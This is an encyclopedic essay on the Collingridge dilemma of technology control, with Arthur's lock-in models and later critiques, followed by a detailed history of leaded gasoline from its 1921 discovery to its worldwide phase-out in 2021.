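# The Collingridge dilemma and the entrenchment of deployed technologies

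## Collingridge's argument and the terms it needs

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when a society can control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is difficult and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control.

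Collingridge's argument starts from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change the technology to avoid them. In the philosopher Marvin Croy's reconstruction, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can change a technology early in its life but know too little about its social consequences to justify controlling it. Later they know about the harmful effects, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

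Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life that cars would bring. Today those effects are well known, but changing the car means changing a great deal else. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn".

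Either of the dilemma's two claims can be false while the other is true. Prediction is unreliable because people lack knowledge, and change is difficult because it takes money, time and power. The dilemma does not apply to a new technology whose harms are easy to foresee, or to an old one that is easy to replace. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the argument also assumes an early phase and a late one, and that Collingridge was not very specific about where either begins. The dilemma therefore does not specify a date by which a society has to act.

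### Why Collingridge gave up on better forecasts

Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma had tried to improve prediction. The standard tool was Bayesian decision theory. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each choice, gives each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each choice, and takes the choice with the highest total. Decision theorists call this deciding under risk. The method works for an insurer, who knows what kinds of accident happen and roughly how often.

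Collingridge held that people who develop a new technology face what he called decision under ignorance. They cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them, and more research into probabilities does not help with the outcomes they have missed. A planner in 1908, for example, could not have assigned even a low probability to the smog of the 1950s, because nobody had thought that exhaust gases could cause smog.

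Collingridge's argument drew on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it, so knowledge grows by finding errors. Collingridge applied this idea to decisions and rejected what he called the justificationist view, that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat this fallibilism, the view that error is an unavoidable part of human life, as the foundation of his approach. If mistakes are inevitable and nobody can predict which ones will occur, it is sensible to prefer decisions that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong.

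He called that property corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and remove its costs quickly and at little expense. Corrigibility depends on the cost of monitoring, the harm the error does while it lasts, the response time, and the control cost. The response time is the time between discovering a mistake and the remedy taking effect, and the control cost is the cost of applying the remedy. Where nobody can know the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, since a planner who abandons them loses less money.

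Collingridge regarded three pieces of advice as equivalent: making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping future options open. A supply system made up of many small units satisfies all three better than one with a few very large units, because its operators can close, replace or redesign one unit at a time. He wrote that high flexibility is generally expensive, and much of the later argument about his remedy depends on that admission.

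### What makes change expensive

Entrenchment is the process by which a technology becomes harder to change as other technologies, firms, habits and rules come to depend on it. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence. Once one developed technology has adjusted to another, changing the first means changing the second, and then whatever has adjusted to the second. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train, which can keep moving but only along its track.

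Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite the dilemma stop there, although Collingridge named several further obstacles. One is competition, whether between firms, states or regional blocs. Collingridge saw that it can reduce the number of alternatives, contrary to what one might expect. When every rival assumes the same technology is the future, they all compete to improve it and nobody explores anything else.

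Collingridge illustrated the subtler "hedging circle" with forecasts of energy demand. To be safe, forecasters assume generous growth in the economy and in electricity use. Planners then measure the cost of a mistake as the cost of failing to meet that demand. By this measure, building another large power station seems cautious, while spending on efficiency or smaller local plants seems risky. The planners build the power station, electricity is plentiful, consumers adjust to having it, demand rises, and the forecast comes true. Unlike entrenchment, which makes a known mistake costly to repair, the hedging circle keeps anyone from noticing the mistake, because consumers use the surplus that would have revealed it.

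Long lead times and large scale make mistakes in a technology harder to repair. Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: a long time between decision and operation, large units, a high share of capital in the cost, and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise blocks built from prefabricated systems, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large size may bring economies once a project is running, but if the project turns out to be a mistake, it also lengthens the response time and raises the control cost.

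Collingridge thought that experts attached to an entrenched technology tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work. Dogmatism flourishes where scrutiny is light or secret, where one side gets most of the money for expertise, and where a few people dominate a field, as one authority on environmental lead did in the 1930s. He saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, provided that institutions expected them to disagree and let them criticise one another openly, so his solution did not depend on finding neutral experts.

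### Entrenchment, lock-in and the irreversible

Entrenchment comes in degrees. Nearly every technology in wide use is somewhat entrenched, and people often replace entrenched technologies when the gain is large enough. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a change most people would prefer no longer happens in practice. A city built around the car may be locked in, since rebuilding it would be possible but ruinous. Irreversibility is stronger still, and means that a change cannot be undone no matter what resources are spent, as when a species goes extinct.

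The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the best-known explanation of how sensible people could become locked in to a technology when most of them would be better off with another. Many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning they become more valuable to the next user as more people use them. In some cases, this is because engineers learn from experience and improve the design. In others, users depend on each other. For example, a railway benefits from using the same track gauge as connecting railways, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* notes.

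*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the theory, contains the simplest case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose technology A gives its first adopter a benefit of 10, and each adoption raises the benefit to the next adopter by 1. Technology B starts at 8 but improves by 3 with each adoption. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses the technology with the greater benefit at that moment. The first chooses A, because 10 is more than 8. The second also chooses A, which now offers 11 while B still offers 8. B never gets a user, so it never improves. After ten people have chosen, their combined benefit is 145. If all ten had chosen B, it would have been 215.

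Everyone in this example chose sensibly. The first adopter would have had to give up 2 units to get B started, for the benefit of strangers who came later.

With the same numbers, a remedy becomes more expensive as more people adopt A. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 units to the first adopter of B would have been enough, because B would then have been worth 11 to the second adopter and A only 10. After ten adoptions of A, the next person gets 20 from A and 8 from B, and needs a subsidy of 12 to switch. The three after that need 9, 6 and 3, so bringing B level with A costs 30 units in all. After a hundred adoptions of A, the total is 1,785. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in. A large enough subsidy can still overturn the outcome, so lock-in is different from irreversibility.

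Arthur's main model adds chance. Suppose half the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B, the preference is worth 4 units to them, they arrive in random order, and each adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's value. While neither technology is far ahead, people follow their preferences and the lead moves at random. Once one technology leads by five adoptions, even those who prefer the other do better by choosing it, and from then on its lead can only grow. With these numbers, that happens after 25 adopters on average. The order of arrival decides the winner, so an observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order could not predict it. The political scientist Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the result is important because it "made conditional" the prevailing view that markets choose the best technology.

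The model proves that lock-in to the worse technology can happen if, as Arthur openly assumes, adopters cannot wait and nobody owns either technology. The second assumption matters a good deal because a firm that owned B would have had a reason to pay the first few users. Not all technologies have increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites fill up. Two technologies can also share a market if the improvement of both levels off.

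Real examples are harder to establish than the theorem. Arthur suggests that steam might have been a better way to drive cars than petrol, and cites a 1970 NASA study that found a steam engine could match the weight of a conventional one with fuel costs no higher. But this is an estimate for an engine that nobody had developed on the same scale. Every such case has this problem, because the losing technology was never developed far enough to show how good it could have been. Arthur also dates petrol's decisive lead in North America to between 1896 and 1898. If that is right, one important choice about the car was already being settled a decade before the date at which Collingridge treats the car as easy to change.

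### What flexibility is worth

Collingridge conceded that corrigibility costs money. Croy's objection starts from that concession and concerns how much corrigibility is worth paying for. In an invented example, two technologies do the same job, and choosing either one may turn out to be a mistake that does 10 units of harm a year until someone corrects it.

| | Flexible technology | Inflexible technology |
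|---|---|---|
| Years to detect the mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Years to replace the technology | 1 | 10 |
| Harm over that time, at 10 units a year | 30 | 120 |
| Cost of making the change | 5 | 50 |
| Total cost of a mistake | 35 | 170 |

The flexible technology saves 135 units if there is a mistake. Suppose it costs 90 units more to build. The buyer pays the 90 whether or not there is a mistake, so flexibility is worth buying only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 90/135, or two thirds.

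That threshold is high, but it depends heavily on the harm. At 100 units of harm a year, the saving rises to 945, and flexibility is worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake is only one in ten. At 1 unit a year, the saving is only 54, so the extra 90 is not worth spending even if a mistake is certain. To decide whether to buy flexibility, the buyers need to estimate how likely the mistake is and how bad it would be, which according to Collingridge nobody can do early on.

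Croy illustrates the point with Collingridge's own example of the car. If no one in 1908 could have anticipated what cars would do to the air, no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution either, and the instruments for it did not exist. Mistakes may be certain, but they could be rare or trivial. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and the advice to "be corrigible" doesn't specify what share to spend. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, going ahead less flexibly can be more reasonable. He also doubts the advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some options and opens others. The number of desirable options left open is what matters, and judging that again takes foresight.

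Collingridge had a reply to part of this. He compared the decision-maker to someone steering a vehicle through unknown country, who cannot know what lies ahead but can know how well the vehicle steers. "Flexibility is thus to be judged from the system itself", he wrote. In the worked example, an engineer can estimate the years needed for replacement and the cost of the change from the size of the units, the capital they tie up and the infrastructure they need, without knowing what will go wrong. The time to detect the mistake is the same for both technologies, so it does not affect the comparison. Whatever the harm turns out to be, being wrong about the flexible technology has less serious consequences. When two designs cost about the same, this ranking is enough to choose between them.

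It does not settle how much extra to pay for flexibility, so Croy's objection stands on that point. His own remedy is more modest than Collingridge's. He argues that in complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer any path over another. With a little knowledge, the reasonable policy is to pursue a variety of alternatives and make sure some of them are corrigible. As knowledge improves, the case for particular paths gets stronger and the need for variety declines. Under this policy, a society does not have to pay for flexibility in everything. The assumption of some knowledge also fits most technologies better than the assumption of total ignorance. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908, because by then people had decades of experience with cars.

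Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that a class of similar decisions can also supply the rough estimates needed to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the technology in question will perform. For example, a record of how often large, slow, capital-heavy projects have disappointed gives some idea of the odds for the next one. Croy could reasonably call that a prediction. If it is one, Collingridge's advice works only if it allows a little of the forecasting he wanted to do without, and the advice seems better with that change.

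### What later readers left out

Genus and Stirling examined how writers on responsible innovation use Collingridge's work. Responsible innovation is an approach, prominent in European research policy, in which researchers and firms are expected to consider the social effects of their work while they are still developing it. Genus and Stirling found that these writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his thought. They quote the famous passage, and the more detailed accounts mention corrigibility, but they tend to omit competition, dogmatism and the diseconomies of scale.

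They also neglect the politics of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that policy works better when it proceeds in small steps, with the people affected adjusting to each other along the way, than when it is centrally planned. Collingridge thought societies ought to avoid decisions that they cannot take incrementally. He wanted disparate interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto, and he wanted entrenched technologies to remain under scrutiny alongside new ones. Genus and Stirling therefore see his work as centrally about accountability, that is, about who can challenge a decision and how late they can still reverse it.

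Collingridge's premise was that too little is known in the early stages of a technology to warrant control, and his advice was about which designs to prefer. Some critics nevertheless read the dilemma as a plea to regulate early. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to internet regulation, finds an "implicit solution" in the dilemma in the form of pre-emptive control. It links this to the precautionary principle, which it describes as holding back innovations until their developers can prove them harmless. This reading fairly describes how some later writers use the dilemma, but it describes Collingridge poorly. The worry about holding back innovation does have some basis, since Liebert and Schmidt, who are sympathetic to Collingridge, think that his criteria, taken seriously, could end the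 development of new technologies altogether.

Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power would get a real say. They also argue that small steps fit awkwardly with a problem such as climate change, which seems to call for fast and sweeping changes.

### Where the dilemma binds and where it does not

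Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that experience since 1980 refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, which implies that societies can never control the harms of their technologies. He distinguishes between knowledge conditions and control conditions. Knowledge conditions are what people must know to manage a risk: what it is, what causes it and what would reduce it. Control conditions are the legal, political and technical capacity to act on that knowledge. The two conflict in the way Collingridge described, but much more severely for some risks than for others.

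The tension is mildest where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A factory may use a new process but emit a known substance with known effects. Parson writes, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation are of this kind. Regulators usually act late and often fail at first, then catch up, as they did with polluting cars. Parson adds that this depends on the environment being able to withstand the damage without collapsing in the meantime.

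Complex systems that can fail catastrophically are harder to understand, yet Parson counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the well-managed risks. The feared outcome is so plain that hardly anyone opposes strict control, and a limited number of competent organisations can build precaution into equipment, training and routine. Collingridge, by contrast, regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. Parson cites projections of no radiation deaths among the public from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and practically none from Fukushima in 2011, where the evacuation killed about fifty people. For Chernobyl, Parson gives roughly 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected later ones, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. Parson grants that a few decades may be too short a test for rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and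 the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems. Parson and Collingridge can both be right, because Parson counts deaths, whereas much of Collingridge's complaint was about the time and money it takes to abandon a reactor programme that turns out to be a mistake.

Parson is more hesitant about his remaining group of successes, which involves extreme risks from scientific research itself, such as early experiments in recombining DNA, work that makes dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and collisions in new particle accelerators. These are the cases where knowledge is weakest, since relevant experts disagreed about whether there was any danger at all. They are also the easiest to control, because public funders can attach conditions or halt the work, and the researchers form small, close networks. The DNA and accelerator research went ahead without catastrophe, which Parson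 allows may be due to good management or to luck.

The worst-managed risks have been harms that work by a mechanism nobody had recognised. Examples include photochemical smog, the build-up of pesticides in animals, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. In each case, the substance was already in use on a large scale and people thought it harmless, at least at low levels. When a scientist identifies the mechanism, honest doubt gets mixed with the arguments of firms that have something to lose, and regulators may lack the powers or the methods to respond. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. This considerably amends Collingridge's argument. The car of 1908 was dangerous to the air more because no one understood the chemistry of its exhaust than because it was new.

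Other risks depend mostly on how people use a technology. Parson's examples include smartphones and social media, genetic enhancement of children, and the possibility that cheap climate engineering would weaken the will to cut emissions. Studying the technology alone cannot reveal such effects, so Collingridge's point about knowledge applies fully. These risks are also hard to control, because the same product does both good and harm, and rules aimed at behaviour are hard to enforce and may intrude on people's liberty.

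The fields that public debate groups under one name are the worst defined of all. Parson's list of them includes nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Each name covers activities with quite different risks, so a law aimed at the whole field can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because small technical advances put their work outside the legal definitions.

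Parson expects more of these difficult cases and recommends that regulators respond to them earlier and on weaker evidence than they now accept, including by limiting some research. This policy will produce false alarms, in which regulators restrict something whose danger later proves negligible or nonexistent. Parson therefore wants controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redraw as they learn, which would give the rules the same corrigibility that Collingridge wanted technologies to have. Parson acknowledges a political drawback, which is that technical agencies would need the authority to change the rules as the evidence changes, and this would move some power away from elected bodies.

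## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

According to Parson, leaded gasoline should have been one of the easier risks to manage, because lead does harm in a familiar way. Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, wrote in the first century that lead "makes the mind give way", and by 1920 doctors had long seen lead poisoning in painters, printers and smelters. Oil companies nevertheless sold leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1923 until 2021.

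### Knock and two ways to stop it

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more power out of the same fuel, but it also heats the mixture, and past a certain point the part the flame has not reached explodes by itself. Engineers call this knock, after the sound it makes. It wastes power and can damage the engine, so in the early 1920s it limited how powerful and economical a car could be.

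Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, began looking in 1916 for a gasoline additive that would stop engine knock. Thomas Midgley, who later developed the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, led the research. On 9 December 1921, Midgley's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. Tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that dissolves in gasoline. In the heat of the cylinder it breaks up into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause knock, and much of the lead then leaves through the exhaust as dust. A penny's worth was enough for a gallon, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the dispute over the additive.

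Alcohol also stopped knock. Two months earlier, Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote him telling the audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". A blend with 10 to 20 percent alcohol worked as well as lead, and by 1925 about two dozen other industrial countries used such blends routinely.

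Lead looked cheaper than alcohol. Midgley thought that alcohol made from straw, cornstalks and other farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, so the alcohol in a gallon of 20 percent blend would have cost 40 cents. The Ford Motor Company later put the cost of alcohol much lower, at 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At 20 cents, the alcohol in the blend would have cost 4 cents and replaced a fifth of a gallon of gasoline, so lead's price advantage would have been small at most. As with Arthur's steam car, nobody in America developed alcohol fuel far enough to settle how it compared with the technology that won.

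Profit mattered at least as much. Any distiller could sell alcohol, whereas General Motors and its partners controlled the supply of tetraethyl lead. In 1923 Midgley estimated that they could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors hired DuPont, the chemical company that owned part of it, to make tetraethyl lead. In August 1924 the two companies joined with Standard Oil of New Jersey to market it through a new firm. They called the firm the Ethyl Corporation, leaving the word "lead" out of the name.

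Kovarik also cites a history that DuPont's legal staff drafted in 1936, which suggests that General Motors first saw lead as a stopgap. GM expected gasoline to run out or become too expensive in about 25 years. It wanted high-compression engines on the road by then because they would be easy to switch to alcohol. Drillers opened large new oilfields in the late 1920s, which removed the reason to switch.

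By April 1925, with money committed to lead, Midgley was telling chemists that it was "the only material available" for preventing knock. Kovarik regards this as deceit, and the companies' letters support him. Later that year Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that blends of gasoline with benzol prevented knock as well as Ethyl gasoline or better. But benzol is mostly benzene, which was later found to cause cancer, so it matters which alternative the industry would have chosen.

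### The decision, 1922 to 1926

An official warning about leaded gasoline came four months before sales began on 1 February 1923. The historians Rosner and Markowitz found it in the archives of the US Public Health Service and describe it in *A 'Gift of God'?*. On 11 October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the assistant surgeon general that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He proposed to rely on industry for data. When the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman about safety that December, Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously,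 "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline. In September 1923 the company asked the bureau to issue no progress reports to the press. In June 1924 it obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case the letters leaked.

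Meanwhile, men who made concentrated tetraethyl lead were dying. The liquid enters the body through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. Workers called DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, the House of the Butterflies because so many of them saw imaginary insects. At Standard Oil's Bayway plant, also in New Jersey, five of 49 workers died in the last days of October 1924, and 35 more had severe symptoms, including tremors and hallucinations. Rosner and Markowitz count at least six earlier deaths at Deepwater and Dayton. Kovarik puts the total for the three plants higher, at 19 or more.

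New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and many other places banned the fuel, New York City for more than three years. The Bureau of Mines reported no apparent danger to the public in findings released the day after the fifth Bayway death. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street or garage.

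Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline on 5 May 1925, after motorists had bought about 300 million gallons. The date comes from *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), the report of the scientific committee that the surgeon general appointed after his conference on the subject. Speakers at the conference also referred to the halt as having already happened, although several histories say the company announced it at the end of the conference. The report dates the conference to 20 May, so Needleman and Gee's date of 24 May is a mistake.

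The conference lasted one day. A New York newspaper reported that the organisers had expected four or five days and had decided at the last minute not to discuss alternatives to lead. A short conference suited the industry, but Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the industry's strongest critic, also asked for one. He told the meeting that he and his colleagues had come at their own expense and hoped to finish that evening.

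Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist working with the company, promised that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said nobody should discard so useful a material on the basis of opinions. This left the critics to prove harm from a fuel that had been on sale for little more than two years. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, that a company must prove such a substance harmless before selling it. The drawbacks of applying that rule widely would depend on how often such suspicions turn out to be false.

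David Edsall, a dean at Harvard, thought the evidence showed a considerable hazard but could not say how large it was. He said the only way to find out would be to carefully observe large numbers of people while the fuel was in general use around them. This is very close to Collingridge's dilemma, since the fuel would be everywhere by the time anyone could make those observations. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to all the gasoline Americans were expected to burn would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton doubted that precautions could work outside a factory and asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?"

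Henderson raised a legal problem that he considered more important than the fuel itself. The surgeon general had no authority to forbid leaded gasoline and could not even spend money investigating it without an act of Congress. If gasoline had been a food, the government would have had full powers. In Parson's terms, the control conditions were missing when control would have been easiest.

The committee of seven scientists had about seven months to investigate. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 134 drove cars on leaded gasoline or handled it in garages and filling stations, 57 did similar work with unleaded gasoline, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. The members stressed that they had studied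 few people over a short time, and that wider use might bring chronic disease they could not have detected. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the surgeon general to ask Congress for money to continue it.

The government never did that research. Kehoe argued that it should continue at the industry's expense, and for about 40 years it did. Charles-Edward Winslow, a member of the committee, recommended continuing the search for safer additives, but the final report left this out. The Public Health Service suggested a maximum amount of lead per gallon, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily, but the government never issued the regulations that the committee had made a condition of its approval.

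### What Henderson foresaw

A month before the conference, Henderson had predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually, and lead poisoning develop so "insidiously", that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". He added that large numbers of cars would have been sold by then. Historians often date these words to the conference, but Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, traces them to a speech on 21 April 1925. Henderson described both the harm and the entrenchment 55 years before Collingridge published his book.

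Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain the outcome, although nobody in 1925 knew how large the harm would be. Henderson calculated that a man spending ten hours in heavy New York traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead, which implies roughly 110 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Reid Hunt, a member of the committee, tentatively estimated 0.02 micrograms, partly because an Ethyl laboratory test suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. By about 1970, levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities. Allowing for the difference between heavy traffic and ordinary city air, Henderson's figure was probably much too high and Hunt's was about a hundred times too low. Nobody yet knew that lead could lower children's intelligence without making them visibly ill. The experts knew what kind of harm to look for, and several said how to measure it, but no independent body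 had the money and authority to do so.

### How lead became hard to remove

By the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead, and Sunoco was the only major brand without it. Because carmakers could count on leaded fuel, they could build engines with higher compression, which needed gasoline that would not knock. Refiners could raise octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knock, with a cheap lead additive. Without it, they would have had to refine gasoline differently or use more crude oil. Each industry's investment made it more expensive for the other to change.

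Ethyl also used its contracts to keep rivals out. It refused to let wholesalers handle its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol or benzene in other fuels. The Justice Department sued, and Ethyl lost in the district court in 1938 and in the Supreme Court in 1940. By 1939, the plant that made Agrol, an alcohol blend once sold at 2,000 Midwestern filling stations, had already closed. Agrol sold at the same price as leaded gasoline but cost dealers an extra penny to handle. Rivals could not easily compete on safety either, because in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered them to stop criticising Ethyl gasoline and had described it as "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

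Kehoe dominated research on the health effects of lead. He was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded with a gift of $130,000. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body excretes it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. American authorities now recommend intervention when a child's level reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

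Kehoe's argument depended on comparing exposed people with unexposed ones, but his unexposed people had lead in them too. At the 1925 conference, Edsall said this made Kehoe's results unusable, and Howard Haggard of Yale suggested that the comparison group might have absorbed lead from the fuel itself. Kehoe later tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and concluded that such levels were natural and therefore harmless. Neither conclusion followed, because the lead might have come from human activity, and even a natural amount of a poison can do harm.

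Leaded gasoline complicates Collingridge's picture, in which people learn about a technology's effects as it spreads. Its growing use hid the evidence of the mistake, as in Collingridge's hedging circle, by contaminating the people with whom researchers might have compared its victims. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, point out that scientists could not have identified the effects of low doses until the phase-out had begun, because before then virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

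### How it ended

The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, Patterson found that lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He built an unusually clean laboratory, then measured lead in ocean water, old ice and ancient remains. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

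Because of Patterson's position, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and trustees of his university asked his chairman to dismiss him. But he and Kehoe testified a week apart at Senate hearings in 1966, and the industry's view was no longer the only one heard.

The decisive commercial change was the adoption of catalytic converters, which had little to do with lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, decided to meet the standards with converters. A converter passes exhaust over a metal such as platinum, which helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead makes the metal useless, so General Motors, which had helped create leaded gasoline, now needed gasoline without lead. The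 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, required suppliers to provide nearly lead-free gasoline for the new cars.

Older cars would still have burned leaded fuel for years, so the agency also proposed a limit on health grounds. It gave much of the work to Bridbord and Hanson, two new employees in their first full-time jobs, partly because few colleagues expected them to succeed. Their first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood, which critics successfully attacked. The second, in January 1973, relied more on evidence that children swallowed lead in dirt and dust near busy roads. The agency avoided relying on Patterson's work because the industry had attacked it heavily, and a defeat over it in court might have brought down the whole rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order requiring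 a decision within 30 days. On 6 December 1973 the agency issued a rule designed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent by 1980.

Ethyl and other manufacturers sued. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court reinstated it in March 1976. The full court held that under this law regulation should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", which ended the requirement that critics first prove injury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

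By the 1970s, controlling lead cost far less than the companies had led regulators to believe. During the oil shortage of 1973, a full-page industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Opponents said that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson report that one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule. They are defending their own work, and the gradual timetable helped refiners adapt, but neither fact fully explains so large a gap between the forecasts and the outcome.

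Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American gasoline fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of children aged one to five with blood lead of at least 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from nearly 80 percent in the late 1970s to under 5 percent in the early 1990s. Lead in food and paint also fell in those years, so gasoline does not account for the whole decline. Still, blood lead followed gasoline lead closely from year to year, and an earlier review of 17 studies on five continents found a median correlation of 0.94 between them. In 1979, Herbert Needleman published research on children's teeth that linked higher lead to a loss of about five IQ points, which suggests that the benefit of reducing lead was larger than regulators could have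 known in 1973.

Further American limits took effect in 1986, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996. Most of Europe phased out leaded fuel between 1998 and 2005. Sales lasted longest in poorer countries, where the United Nations Environment Programme led a campaign to end them. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021.

| Event | Date | Years since Clark's warning |
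|---|---|---|
| Clark's warning | October 1922 | 0 |
| First sale | February 1923 | Less than 1 |
| First city and state bans, all later lifted | Late 1924 | 2 |
| First federal limit issued in the United States | December 1973 | 51 |
| Limit takes effect after the court cases | 1976 | 53 |
| Last sale for road vehicles anywhere | 2021 | Nearly 99 |

If Patterson's 1965 paper counts as the discovery of the mistake, the United States took 11 years to respond. For most of the four decades before the paper, hardly anyone outside the industry was monitoring leaded gasoline. Most of the American delay therefore came from the failure to monitor it, even though the 1926 committee had explicitly asked the government to do so. It is impossible to say how long the response would have taken without catalytic converters, which gave the car industry its own reason to want lead removed.

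### The lead that remains

Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, estimate that leaded gasoline put more than nine million tonnes of lead into the environment. They conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's population had blood lead levels that would prompt action today. They estimate that lead now causes about 900,000 deaths a year and that childhood exposure causes annual economic losses of more than $3.4 trillion. These two figures cover lead from all sources, including batteries, paint and coal, so they do not measure the damage done by gasoline alone.

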